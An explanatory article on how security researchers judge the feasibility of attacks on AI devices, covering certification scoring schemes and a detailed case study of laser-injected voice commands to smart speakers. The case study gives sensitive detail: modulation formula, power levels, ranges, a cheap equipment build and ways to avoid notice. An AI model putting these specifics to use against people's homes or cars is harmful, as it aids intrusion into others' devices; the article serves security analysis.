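# Why Security Researchers Demonstrate Attacks on AI Devices with Consumer Hardware

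## What an attack feasibility study shows

When security researchers find a weakness in an AI device, such as a voice assistant, a car's driver-assistance system or a chip that runs a neural network, they have to decide what equipment to use to demonstrate it. They may use a laboratory set-up that costs more than $10,000 or a few parts that anyone can order online. Either can produce a working attack, but the equipment affects what researchers can conclude about who else could carry it out and how worried the device's owners should be.

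An experiment of this kind is an attack feasibility study. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the ISO/SAE international standard for car security, defines attack feasibility as the "ease of successfully carrying out" the actions that make up an attack. The standard expresses risk as a combination of feasibility and impact (the damage a successful attack does). A feasibility study covers at most the first of these, so it can show that an attack is very easy even if the attack would do little damage.

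The most detailed of the standard's example methods for judging feasibility adds up five factors: the time, skill, knowledge of the target, access to the target, and equipment an attack requires. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) applies them to car electronics. Certification schemes attach points to these factors and sort equipment into classes. Equipment is only one of the five factors, so if a specialist needed half a year to get a $50 tool working, the attack was not easy, at least the first time.

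A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning similarly, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Commodity hardware is equipment that consumers or hobbyists can buy from shops without restriction and at modest cost. Specialised equipment means laboratory or industrial instruments that take effort, money or training to obtain and use. The categories overlap, since a second-hand oscilloscope is a laboratory instrument that hobbyists can buy on an auction site.

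Replicability is whether a different team, with its own equipment, gets the same result. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls such a result "replicated" and uses "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the same measuring system. A team that repeats an attack on the original bench has therefore reproduced it, and would need to get the same result on its own rig to replicate it. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, which makes older papers confusing.

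### Three claims

A published attack can involve three claims that readers easily confuse. The first is that the effect exists, meaning that the signal, sticker or fault does what the researchers predicted. The second is that a stated kind of attacker could use it. The third is that it works on products people actually use.

Researchers can show that an effect exists with any equipment that can produce and measure it, and even the target can be a stand-in. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for vehicles that fools computer-vision models. The researchers put the pattern on a 1:18 scale model of a car and tested it at different angles and distances and in different surroundings. It fooled the models in roughly 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the type of model, which was less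 often than in the simulator. This is decent evidence that the effect survives in the real world, but it isn't evidence about any driver-assistance system on the road.

To show that a particular attacker could use the effect, researchers need equipment that the attacker could plausibly buy, carry and operate from the location specified in the threat model. The equipment can be expensive, and a room full of instruments is acceptable if the stated attacker is an intelligence agency.

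Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to grade this kind of practicality in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on sensors. They score published attacks on the knowledge required, the range, and the price and size of the attacking device. Price falls into five bands, from over $10,000 to under $100, and size ranges from a fixed installation to something hand-held. Attacks often score as practical on some of these measures but not others. A laser that blinds an optical sensor can be hand-held, cost less than $100 and work from more than ten metres away, but keeping the beam on the sensor at that distance often takes a fixed mount. Attacks by radiated electromagnetic interference generally have a short range and need expensive, bulky equipment. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to pick threat models that favour their attack, which may exaggerate how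 practical it is.

The target matters more than the tools when researchers want to show that an attack works on products in use. They need to test the product as its maker ships it, with all the software that surrounds the weak component. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detection component fail more than 70 percent of the time but did not affect the vehicle's behaviour when the full tracking, planning and control software was running. Xiao and colleagues give similar cases. Sound can make a drone's gyroscope give false readings, but flight controllers are unaffected by most disturbances that repeat more than about five times per second.

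The surrounding system can also make an attack's effects worse. A camera stabiliser that acts on a false motion reading will compensate for movement that never happened, shaking the camera. Such effects are hard to predict from the component alone, which is the best argument for testing the whole product.

Software attacks on AI models have the same gap. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 machine-learning models after examining more than 200,000 Android apps. Reading models out of memory, or through side channels (information that leaks through power use, timing or another physical effect), worked in a testbed but often failed on real apps.

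Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish the others. A team that compromises an unmodified retail phone with $100,000 of lab equipment has shown that the effect exists and works on a product, but little about what a hobbyist could do. A team that compromises a bare development board with a $50 circuit has shown that a hobbyist could afford the equipment, but little about whether the attack works on a product.

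### Where the cheap hardware is

"Consumer hardware" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the attacker's tools, the device under attack, or the computer used to prepare the attack.

An attack feasibility study can show that an attack needs only ordinary tools. *Signing Right Away* (2025), for example, describes a weakness in the link between a camera's sensor and its processor, which normally has neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker can feed fabricated video into that link with an adapter that shops sell for ordinary purposes.

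A commodity target matters because anybody can buy another copy and practise on it. One of Breier and Hou's five attacker profiles is an analyst with a "donor unit" from the parts market and no time limit. If every unit contains the same secret key, the analyst never has to touch the victim's car. Other research teams can also buy the same device, which they need to check the results.

A sticker that fools a camera costs very little to print, but somebody first has to compute the pattern, and the computer needed for that is easy to overlook. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing AI models that interpret physical scenes, applied its attacks digitally instead of printing them, and ran all its experiments on two data-centre graphics processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Such hardware is far more powerful than what a hobbyist would typically own. But an attacker may need it only once,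 or may rent it or copy a pattern that somebody else has computed.

The three can come in any combination. Cheap tools may attack an expensive server, and costly instruments may attack a $20 chip.

### How access limits the choice

The feasibility of an attack depends first on what the attacker can reach, and then on price. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they need to attack "edge AI", meaning models that run on the device rather than in a data centre.

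An attacker with input and query access can choose what a device's camera or microphone picks up and can observe how the device responds. A printer, loudspeaker or light source is more useful for this than a microscope, especially if it works from a distance without attracting attention. How realistic this attacker is depends on the device. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), calls control of the input a strong and less practical assumption, because phone owners normally decide where to point their cameras. Cars lack this protection because their cameras capture whatever is on the street.

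An attacker with software access controls an app, a driver or the operating system. This usually takes only a laptop, so instrument prices are usually irrelevant. Some processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed, and attackers have used this to make a chip compute incorrectly, a form of fault injection that needs no external tool.

In device capture, the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, try its debug connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection. Attackers have the widest choice of equipment at this level. According to Breier and Hou, tools for disturbing a chip's supply voltage start at tens of dollars, and tools for electromagnetic pulses start at a few hundred. Oesch and colleagues add a further level, laboratory access, for attackers who strip the packaging off a chip and probe its wiring, which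 requires specialised equipment almost by definition.

The levels are not strictly ordered. An attacker who holds a phone does not necessarily control the protected part of its processor, and one with only software access can sometimes inject faults that would seem to require bench equipment. For that reason, Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to include limits on the attacker's resources: the number of queries or measurements, the time, the equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker may use up.

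Access can matter more than equipment. Breier and Hou rated the feasibility of one attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a car component's startup check, in four scenarios with the same equipment rating. They rated it "very low" for the first team to develop the attack, "high" for someone repeating the published method on their own unit, "medium" for a workshop that has the car for a few days, and "low" for a thief who has to remove the component and put it back unnoticed.

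An easier route can also make the demonstration irrelevant. If a debug port on the circuit board exposes a secret key, an attacker has no need to recover that key from power measurements, however cheap the measuring equipment has become. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

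### Reasons for cheap equipment and for specialised equipment

Researchers have several reasons to prefer commodity hardware. They are claims, which the record of published attacks can bear out or contradict.

Cheap equipment surely widens the pool of possible attackers when money is the obstacle, but it changes little when the obstacle is skill or getting near the device. A lower price may not change the official feasibility rating either. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example methods in the car-security standard rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the tools cost.

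Cheap equipment should also make an attack easier to repeat, since other teams can afford it. But hobbyist parts may vary more from unit to unit than calibrated instruments do, which could make results less consistent.

A feasibility study can also be used to persuade. *Signing Right Away* argues that the camera weakness is practical, not theoretical, because the adapter is openly sold. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could get the equipment, but manufacturers can still object that nobody could get inside the camera. When a team at KU Leuven extracted data from protected cloud servers with a home-made module that cost under 50 euros, Intel and AMD published advisories but, as SecurityWeek reported, pointed out that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model.

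Some attacks also need small, inconspicuous equipment, which rules out a rack of instruments. Xiao and colleagues observe that many sensor attacks still rely on laboratory signal generators and amplifiers that do far more than the attack requires. A smartphone can replace the generator in an attack that needs only a single steady tone. However, more range usually requires more power, which increases the equipment's cost and size again.

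A less flattering reason is that university researchers can afford these attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that researchers can mount side-channel attacks on neural networks with off-the-shelf hardware, while the defences may require a redesigned chip, which few academic groups can build.

Some signals are too faint to measure without specialised equipment. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) contrasts graphics processors, whose electromagnetic emission is strong, with small embedded processors, whose emission is so weak that researchers need delicate, costly instruments and sometimes have to open the chip's package.

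Good instruments also help researchers find the cause. Most electromagnetic interference attacks work only at frequencies that the target's wiring picks up, and researchers find those by sweeping across a wide range. A full-featured generator is worth its price during that search. Once the frequency is known, a much simpler source may be enough, so an attack can cost far less to carry out than to discover.

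Finally, specialised equipment helps establish the most that the strongest attacker could do. An attack with cheap tools may fail only because the tools were poor. Oesch and colleagues similarly argue that showing a naive attack fails is not enough, and that a defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts. Breier and Hou cite the example of a cipher protection that used an extra check bit to catch any single flipped bit. It was ineffective against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits at once, but a tester whose tools flipped only one bit at a time would have passed it.

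## How certification schemes score an attacker's equipment

A product can still pass security certification after the testing laboratory breaks it. A good team with enough time and money can probably break most chips, so the laboratory also has to judge how much effort the attack took. Certification schemes express this effort as a points total called attack potential, which is higher for harder attacks.

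The European Union's scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the scoring rules for smartcards (such as bank cards and electronic passports) and similar chips. Like the car-security standard's points method, the rules cover time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. They add a sixth factor for any special test samples the evaluators used.

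### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators score an attack in two phases and add the scores together. Identification is the effort of working out the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product, including building any test equipment. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats it, using step-by-step instructions from the first. The distinction matters, for example, to a bank that issues certified cards, because the bank needs to know how much harm could result if somebody posted the instructions online.

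These are the points for the three factors that vary most in the attacks covered here:

| Factor | Rating | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
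| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several kinds of bespoke | 7 | 8 |

Time earns more points in exploitation than in identification, presumably because a criminal has to repeat the exploitation on every card. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months on a product, so they often estimate how long a full attack would take. They can give extra points for an attack that would take over four months (6 for identification and 10 for exploitation), but only if measurements support the estimate.

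A proficient attacker can follow a detailed procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes. An expert can invent an attack or get a newly published one working. By these definitions, proficient attackers can't use an attack from a research paper until somebody turns the paper into detailed instructions.

Knowledge of the target adds no points if the information is public and up to 9 if only a few people at the manufacturer have it. This factor seldom adds points in exploitation, because ENISA expects the instructions to contain whatever the second attacker needs to know.

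Access mostly means the number of copies of the product that the attacker uses up or collects data from. Fewer than ten copies earn no points, and more than 100 earn 3 for identification and 6 for exploitation. The number is considered impractical above a limit that depends on *n*, the number of units the maker builds. The limit is the lower of 2,000 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) for identification, and the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³) for exploitation. For a product with 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 and 248 copies. ENISA assumes that attackers own their copies and can work on them for as long as they like, which fits a stolen bank card better than a car parked on the street.

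The sixth factor covers samples that make the evaluators' work easier, such as a chip with some protections switched off or one whose secret key they already know. Academic researchers do something similar when they practise on a development board. Evaluators calculate one total for the attack they carried out, adding as many as 9 points for a sample that is hard to get, and another for an attacker without the sample. The lower total normally counts. Evaluators must also check whether a "sibling product" on the open market has similar features and fewer protections, because an attacker could practise on that instead. A hobbyist board with the same chip might well qualify.

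Two other rules can lower the score even when the attacker's tools stay the same. If every copy of a product contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, exploitation earns no points, because the instructions can include the key. When a technique is old enough, the certification body stops giving points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it, so the same chip can get a worse score a few years later.

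The final score is partly negotiated. The laboratory has to justify its ratings, the manufacturer can challenge them, and the certification body makes the decision when the two cannot agree.

### What counts as standard equipment

ENISA describes standard equipment as something an attacker can readily get, for instance from a nearby shop or by downloading it. Specialised equipment takes more effort to acquire. Bespoke equipment may need special production, have restricted distribution or be very expensive. Since these descriptions leave a lot of room for argument, the main criterion is price:

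- Standard equipment costs up to 10,000 euros.
- Specialised equipment costs between 10,000 and 200,000 euros.
- Bespoke equipment costs over 200,000 euros.

These figures are the purchase price of each instrument or workstation, new or refurbished, and ENISA warns that they are "not the cost of an attack". An expert's month of work adds points for time and expertise but does not affect the equipment class. Evaluators also do not add up the prices of separate tools, because by default only the highest class counts. Three tools at 9,000 euros each are therefore classed as standard, even though they cost 27,000 euros together, unless the evaluators treat them as a single workstation.

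The standard class includes expensive equipment as well as cheap equipment. ENISA's list of standard tools includes low-end oscilloscopes, workstations for disturbing a chip electrically, and high-end graphics cards. A high-end graphics card is commodity hardware in that anyone can order one, but it may cost more than the rest of a hobbyist's equipment combined. ENISA doesn't specify whether the list includes data-centre cards, which can cost more than 10,000 euros each.

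A 50-euro circuit and a 9,000-euro instrument receive the same equipment score. If researchers find a way to replace the instrument with the circuit, the score doesn't change, even though many more people can now afford the attack. Readers need the actual price to judge whether a student could afford it.

Price and description sometimes put equipment in different classes. A home-made circuit might be cheap enough to count as standard, but it also fits the description of bespoke equipment because it is specially produced. Since price is the main criterion, "standard" seems the better classification, and the work of designing the circuit would still count as time and expertise in identification.

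Electromagnetic fault injection raises a similar problem. ENISA lists workstations for it as specialised, but Breier and Hou say the simplest tools cost a few hundred dollars, well within the standard price range. The full workstation probably offers better control, but if the simple tool is good enough for a particular attack, evaluators have a good case for rating it as standard. ENISA leaves such borderline decisions to them.

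Equipment that an attacker can rent may also belong in a lower class than its purchase price suggests. A bespoke microscope in a university laboratory, for example, is less exclusive than its price implies, although the attacker still needs somebody who can operate it. Anyone who can operate the most complex tools counts as an expert, so replacing such a tool with a simple one could reduce the points for expertise as well as equipment.

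These prices and points are current. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applied version 2 of ENISA's rules to certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025. The update does not appear to have changed any values. Its list of changes contains only clearer rules on access to the most closely guarded design information and a reference to a new document. The source text for version 2, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), has the same equipment points, price limits and tool list.

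ENISA plans to revise the limits regularly because tools get cheaper and computers get faster. Until the next revision, falling prices will gradually move tools into lower classes.

### One attack with three sets of tools

A hypothetical attack shows how much the equipment class can matter. An expert needs more than a month to find the attack, which scores 5 points for time and 5 for expertise. A proficient attacker can then repeat it in under a week, which adds 4 points for time and 2 for expertise. Knowledge and access add no points because all the necessary information is public and fewer than ten copies of the product are enough. The attack therefore scores 16 points before equipment is counted.

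| Equipment in both phases | Equipment points | Total | Product resists attackers with this attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | 5 + 6 | 27 | Moderate |
| Specialised | 3 + 4 | 23 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Standard | 1 + 2 | 19 | Basic |

The ratings in the last column follow fixed point ranges: 16 to 20 points is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. If the attack scores below 16, the product gets no rating. The ratings in the table hold only if this is the easiest attack that works on the product.

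The class affects which certificate the product can get. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022) has five levels of vulnerability analysis. A product has to resist attackers with Basic potential at levels 1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic at level 3, Moderate at level 4 and High at level 5. The EUCC smartcard rules are for levels 4 and 5. In this example, the product could pass at level 4 as long as the attack needed bespoke equipment. It would fail once somebody got the attack working with specialised equipment, which could still cost 150,000 euros. A later version with a 50-euro circuit would be more alarming but wouldn't change the result.

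Small changes to the example show what else matters:

- **Better instructions.** Suppose a layman could repeat the attack in under an hour. Exploitation would lose 6 points, and the total with specialised equipment would fall from 23 to 17. Switching from specialised to standard equipment saves only 4 points. AI assistance would also reduce the score through time and expertise, if it helps attackers at all.
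- **Cheaper tools for the second attacker only.** The first attacker may need a specialised instrument to find the right frequency, after which a standard one is enough. The total is then 21, which is still Enhanced-Basic.
- **A bespoke tool that is hard to use.** If only an expert can operate it, exploitation earns 2 more points. The total rises to 29, still Moderate.
- **A shared master key.** Exploitation earns nothing, so the totals are 15, 13 and 11, all too low for a rating.

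The total of 15 for the shared key is hard to reconcile with another ENISA rule, that using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate rating. The product gets no rating with either specialised or standard equipment, and neither result conflicts with that rule. When one successful attack opens every device, the price of the tools makes little difference.

### Scoring the same attack for a car

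The CEM also has a general scoring method for products other than smartcards, which gives the whole attack a single score. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the two methods. In the general method, time can earn up to 19 points and equipment up to 9, with none for standard equipment. In the smartcard method, the maximums are 16 and 15 when both phases are added together. Expensive tools therefore count for more in a smartcard's rating than in the ratings of most other products. The general method also scores the "window of opportunity", which is how easily and for how long the attacker can reach the target, whereas the smartcard method counts copies of the target.

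The points method in the car-security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, adapts this method. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, reproduces its points. Standard equipment scores 0, specialised equipment 4, bespoke equipment 7, and several kinds of bespoke equipment 9. An attack with a total of up to 13 points has "high" feasibility, 14 to 19 "medium", 20 to 24 "low", and 25 or more "very low". A "high" rating counts against the car, unlike a High rating under EUCC, which counts in the chip's favour.

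EVITA, an earlier European car-security project, used the same equipment points but a stricter scale for time. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), EVITA's scoring produces a feasibility rating from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest).

The hypothetical attack can be scored under both car methods. It takes an expert one to six months and requires only public information. Access is unlimited because the attacker owns a copy of the component.

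| Equipment | EUCC smartcard method | ISO/SAE 21434 | EVITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | 27, Moderate | 17, medium feasibility | 23, rating 2 of 5 |
| Specialised | 23, Enhanced-Basic | 14, medium feasibility | 20, rating 2 of 5 |
| Standard | 19, Basic | 10, high feasibility | 16, rating 3 of 5 |

The effect of a cheaper demonstration on the official rating depends on both the scheme and the attack. The smartcard class drops each time the tools get cheaper. Under the car methods, the rating stays the same when specialised equipment replaces bespoke equipment, but changes when standard equipment is enough.

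The rating also depends on which attacker is assessed, because the car standard's total doesn't score exploitation separately. A proficient attacker who repeats the attack within a week on their own component scores 10, 7 or 3 points, depending on the equipment, and all three totals mean high feasibility. Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack likewise became much more feasible once others could follow the published method. An analyst who reports a single rating needs to state whose effort it describes.

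The other two methods in the car standard leave out equipment altogether. One rates an attack by distance, so that a remote attack is more feasible than one that requires touching the car. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain, it multiplies four numbers:

*E* = 8.22 × *C* × *V* × *P* × *U*

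*E* is exploitability, *C* is the complexity of the attack, *V* is the attacker's distance from the target, *P* is the privileges needed, and *U* is whether a user must act. For an attack that needs physical access, *V* is 0.2, its lowest value. Even with the highest values for the other three, *E* is only about 0.9, so this method rates every physical attack "very low".

Unsurprisingly, then, the three methods disagree. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite a study which found that the methods are "neither equivalent nor interchangeable" and that their differences could lead to badly informed decisions about risk. Röttgermann and colleagues expect them to give different ratings in most cases. Because the standard recommends all three, two carmakers could follow it properly and still rate the same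 attack differently.

Röttgermann and colleagues also compared the car standard's points method with HEAVENS, a method that many car companies already use. HEAVENS rates four factors, including equipment, but omits time. Across all 256 combinations of the four factors, the two methods gave the same feasibility rating in 189 cases. HEAVENS gave a higher rating in 55 cases and a lower one in 12, and the ratings never differed by more than one class.

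That is good agreement, but to make the comparison they calculated the time score as half the sum of the other four. This assumes that attacks which are difficult in other ways also take longer. The assumption is plausible on average, but it cannot represent an attack that uses simple tools and public information yet takes years to get working. They also point out that experts will disagree about the individual scores, and no way of adding them up can fix that.

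### Applying a smartcard method to connected devices

Phones, cars and voice assistants differ from smartcards in ways that affect the scoring. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry association that develops standards for secure chips and software. Although the group uses the EUCC method, he listed several problems with it in May 2026 and argued that people use it where it was never meant to be used because there are few established alternatives.

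Its use may spread further. *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard, draws on the smartcard guidance for tamper-resistant chips, including "trust anchors", the chips that a larger product relies on for its security.

One of O'Donoghue's objections concerns keys. Smartcards often share a secret key, so losing it is catastrophic for a whole class of cards. Many connected devices have their own keys, so an attacker who extracts one has broken only one device. The danger is that the attacker finds a method that makes it easy to extract the keys from all the others. The exploitation score partly covers this because it measures the effort of attacking the next device, but it does not measure how many devices an attacker could reach. This matters because a bench attack that takes a day per device is much less serious than a remote attack that takes a day for a million devices.

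AI models complicate this argument. If a manufacturer puts the same neural network on every copy of a product, its weights are more like a shared smartcard key than a device-specific one. An attacker who wants to steal the model needs to extract it only once, so by the logic of the shared-key rule, exploitation should earn few points or none. An attacker who targets device owners has to repeat the attack for each victim. Evaluators could therefore reasonably give two different scores to attacks on the same chip with the same equipment, depending on what the attacker wants.

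O'Donoghue also objects to the emphasis on physical attacks, especially fault injection. For connected devices, remote attacks are generally of much greater interest. Counting how many copies of a device an attacker uses up makes sense when the attack destroys chips, but is of little relevance to a remote attack. Connected devices also get regular software updates, while many smartcards cannot be updated easily. A patch can end a software attack within weeks, but the score has no factor for this.

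O'Donoghue's worked example is an attack on the protected part of a Qualcomm phone processor, in which the attackers had to find and combine four vulnerabilities. He rates the identification of each one at 6 to 8 points, based on one expert, one phone, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work, though by ENISA's table these ratings add up to 8 or 9. Evaluators score the attack as a whole, so they count the expert and the equipment once and add up only the time. If the four steps together took between one and four months, identification would earn 11 points, just 2 or 3 more than for a single vulnerability. That seems low for an attack that needs all four, and it supports his complaint that the method barely considers attacks with several parts.

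The price classes also don't help rate software attacks, which mostly need a computer. O'Donoghue proposes assessing software tools differently from hardware, using three levels that don't involve price. At the lowest level, a product resists attackers who use publicly available tools and have limited time and little expertise on the target. At the middle level, it resists attackers with significant expertise who write or adapt their own tools. At the highest level, it resists attackers who also have much more time for analysis and for developing tools.

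## Laser and ultrasound commands to voice assistants

In November 2019, researchers in Japan and the United States disclosed that voice assistants respond to a flickering laser beam as if it were speech. Someone who can see a smart speaker through a window can use a laser to silently tell it to open the garage. The full study, *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr et al., 2020), appeared at the USENIX Security conference the following August. The researchers started with laboratory instruments and ended with a cheap laser pointer, so their study is useful for comparing what can be proved with each kind of equipment.

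### Why a microphone responds to light

Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) microphones, which have tiny moving parts made like a computer chip. Sound bends a thin diaphragm beside a fixed plate. This changes the capacitance between the two, and a small chip turns that change into a voltage. The rest of the device receives only the voltage, with no record of what caused it.

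To inject a command, the attacker makes the beam's brightness follow the sound wave of the spoken words:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × (1 + *k* × *m*(*t*))

*P*(*t*) is the beam's power at time *t*, *P*₀ is its average power, *m*(*t*) is the sound wave scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and *k* (between 0 and 1) is how strongly the brightness varies. The microphone's voltage rises and falls with the light, so the device processes *m*(*t*) as if it were sound. Sugawara and colleagues found that a larger variation in brightness produced a proportionally louder signal, and that the microphone picked up the whole range of audible frequencies.

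Light can affect the voltage in two ways. If it reaches the chip, it generates a current in the transistors (the photoelectric effect). It also heats the diaphragm and the air next to it, which expand and contract as the brightness changes (the photoacoustic effect). The team tried to separate the two effects by opening a microphone and aiming a focused beam at one part at a time. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip, where less than 0.1 milliwatts (mW) was enough to overload the microphone. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that signal, but the diaphragm still responded to light.

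This didn't settle which effect dominates in an intact microphone. Three of the researchers, Cyr, Sugawara and Fu, later acknowledged in *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* that the original work had offered "only passing conjectures" about the cause. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller answer in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena*, after testing eight commercial microphones with several lasers and a vacuum chamber. The pressure wave from heated air weakens as the surrounding air gets thinner, so the chamber let them isolate that effect from the others. With blue light, heated air was the main cause in seven of the eight microphones. Infrared light passes through the diaphragm more easily and reaches the chip. In six of the eight, it produced a photoelectric signal 2 to 100 times stronger than the photoacoustic one.

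The attack doesn't require a vacuum chamber, but manufacturers need to know why it works to fix the problem. Some manufacturers already cover the chip with opaque resin, for example, which would do little against a blue laser that works mainly by heating the air.

### From laboratory instruments to a laser pointer

The first experiment used a bare microphone on a small circuit board. The team controlled the beam with a laboratory laser driver, the circuit that sets a laser's brightness, and measured the results with a light sensor and an oscilloscope. They sent a single tone by light and saw the same tone in the microphone's output, with no noticeable distortion. Measuring both the light and the voltage let them attribute the signal to the light. If they had started with a finished smart speaker and it had not responded, they could not have known whether the problem was the microphone, the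 speech recognition or their aim. The experiment did not show that a voice assistant would act on a command sent by light.

"Light Commands" reports tests on 17 consumer devices, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a security camera and a thermostat. The researchers put each device in a closed box about 30 cm from the laser and used motorised mirrors to centre the beam on the microphone opening. They then looked for the lowest laser power that worked, using four commands that ranged from asking the time to opening a garage door. A device counted as vulnerable at a given power only if it recognised every word of all four commands in three consecutive attempts. This rule is strict, since a device with an independent 90 percent chance of recognising each command would pass all 12 trials only 28 percent of the time.

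All 17 devices were vulnerable. The minimum laser power needed ranged from 0.5 mW for a Google Home speaker to 60 mW for a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone. Five devices needed less than 5 mW, the US limit for consumer laser pointers.

The mirrors kept the aim constant, so the team could attribute these differences to the devices. In one case they could also separate the effect of software from that of hardware, because a Facebook Portal Mini used the same microphone for two assistants but needed 1 mW for commands to Amazon's and 6 mW for commands to Facebook's.

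The team counted a command as successful if the assistant recognized it, so "open the garage door" counted even with no garage door connected. They looked separately at what voice commands could do to connected products. They could unlock a Tesla without a PIN but could not start it without the key nearby. They could start a Ford's engine, but it cut out as soon as they shifted out of "park".

The team next measured range under more realistic conditions, replacing the mirrors with a telephoto lens on a geared tripod head and aiming by hand. At 60 mW, the attack worked on 11 of the 17 devices at the end of a 50-metre corridor, but its maximum range on the phones and the tablet was between 5 and 20 metres. The team then tried the five most sensitive devices at 5 mW in a 110-metre corridor, and the attack worked on two of them, the Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus, at the far end.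 The study's reported range of 110 metres is therefore the length of the corridor, and the real maximum is unknown.

The pass rule also understates some of the ranges for a burglar, who needs a command to work only once. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. Its official range is 20 metres, but the garage-door command still worked ten times out of ten at 25 metres.

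In the corridor tests, the microphones faced the laser, which is unrealistic for speakers with microphones on top. The team then stood a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor window sill and aimed down at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The attack worked with a 5 mW beam through a closed double-glazed window, even though wind was shaking the laser. The team tested only one device on one night, but this is the study's best evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory.

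The team then built a version from products that a consumer could easily buy. They replaced the laboratory laser with a cheap laser pointer, and the driver, which cost about $1,500, with one for about $300. A laptop and a $30 headphone amplifier supplied the sound. This set-up controlled a Google Home from 15 metres, and from 110 metres once they added the telephoto lens.

Only this stage showed that somebody without a laboratory could assemble the equipment. It was also the narrowest test, since the Google Home was the most sensitive of the 17 devices. The cheap version would probably work on the other four low-power devices too, because a microphone responds to the light regardless of what produced it. The remaining 12 need a stronger beam than a legal pointer provides. Such beams are easier to get than they should be, because some pointers the team bought with a 5 mW label emitted up to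 1 watt, which can blind somebody instantly.

The cheap set-up and the laboratory one both reached 110 metres, the full length of the corridor, so the laboratory version might have gone further in a longer one.

Both laser drivers count as standard equipment under ENISA's smartcard rules, so switching to the cheaper one would not change the equipment score, but it might change the expertise score. Sugawara and colleagues built the cheaper version partly because inexperienced users would find the laboratory parts hard to assemble and test.

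### Seeing the target and owning a copy

The threat model assumes that the attacker has a line of sight to the microphone and can study another device of the same model. The attacker cannot touch the target device, tamper with its software or trick its owner into helping.

An attacker could plausibly have line of sight to a speaker on a window sill, but not to one at the back of a room or behind a curtain. Phones are harder targets because they move around and require a more powerful laser. Thick fabric over the microphone may block the beam, though thin fabric did not protect the Google Home Mini.

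*U-M researchers hack devices with laser “Light Commands”* (2019), a University of Michigan news item, described the attack as shining laser pointers at devices from hundreds of feet away. This description omits the lens, the tripod and the careful aiming. The team avoided precise aiming by using a laser flashlight whose beam covered the whole speaker, but this worked only to about 10 metres and took 1 watt of power.

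The owner might also notice the attack, because a coloured spot appears on the device, its indicator lights come on, and it answers aloud. An attacker can first tell the device to lower its volume, and can use infrared light to hide the spot. The team tested infrared only at 30 cm, because an invisible beam is dangerous to anyone who walks into it. An attacker outside a closed window may not hear the device's replies, so having the device ask a simple random question before it carries out a sensitive command would be a decent defence.

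Needing a similar device restricts an attacker much less, because anyone can buy one. The attack must still transfer from the attacker's unit to the victim's. Sugawara and colleagues tested this on other units they had of the same models and did not need to adjust the attack for each one.

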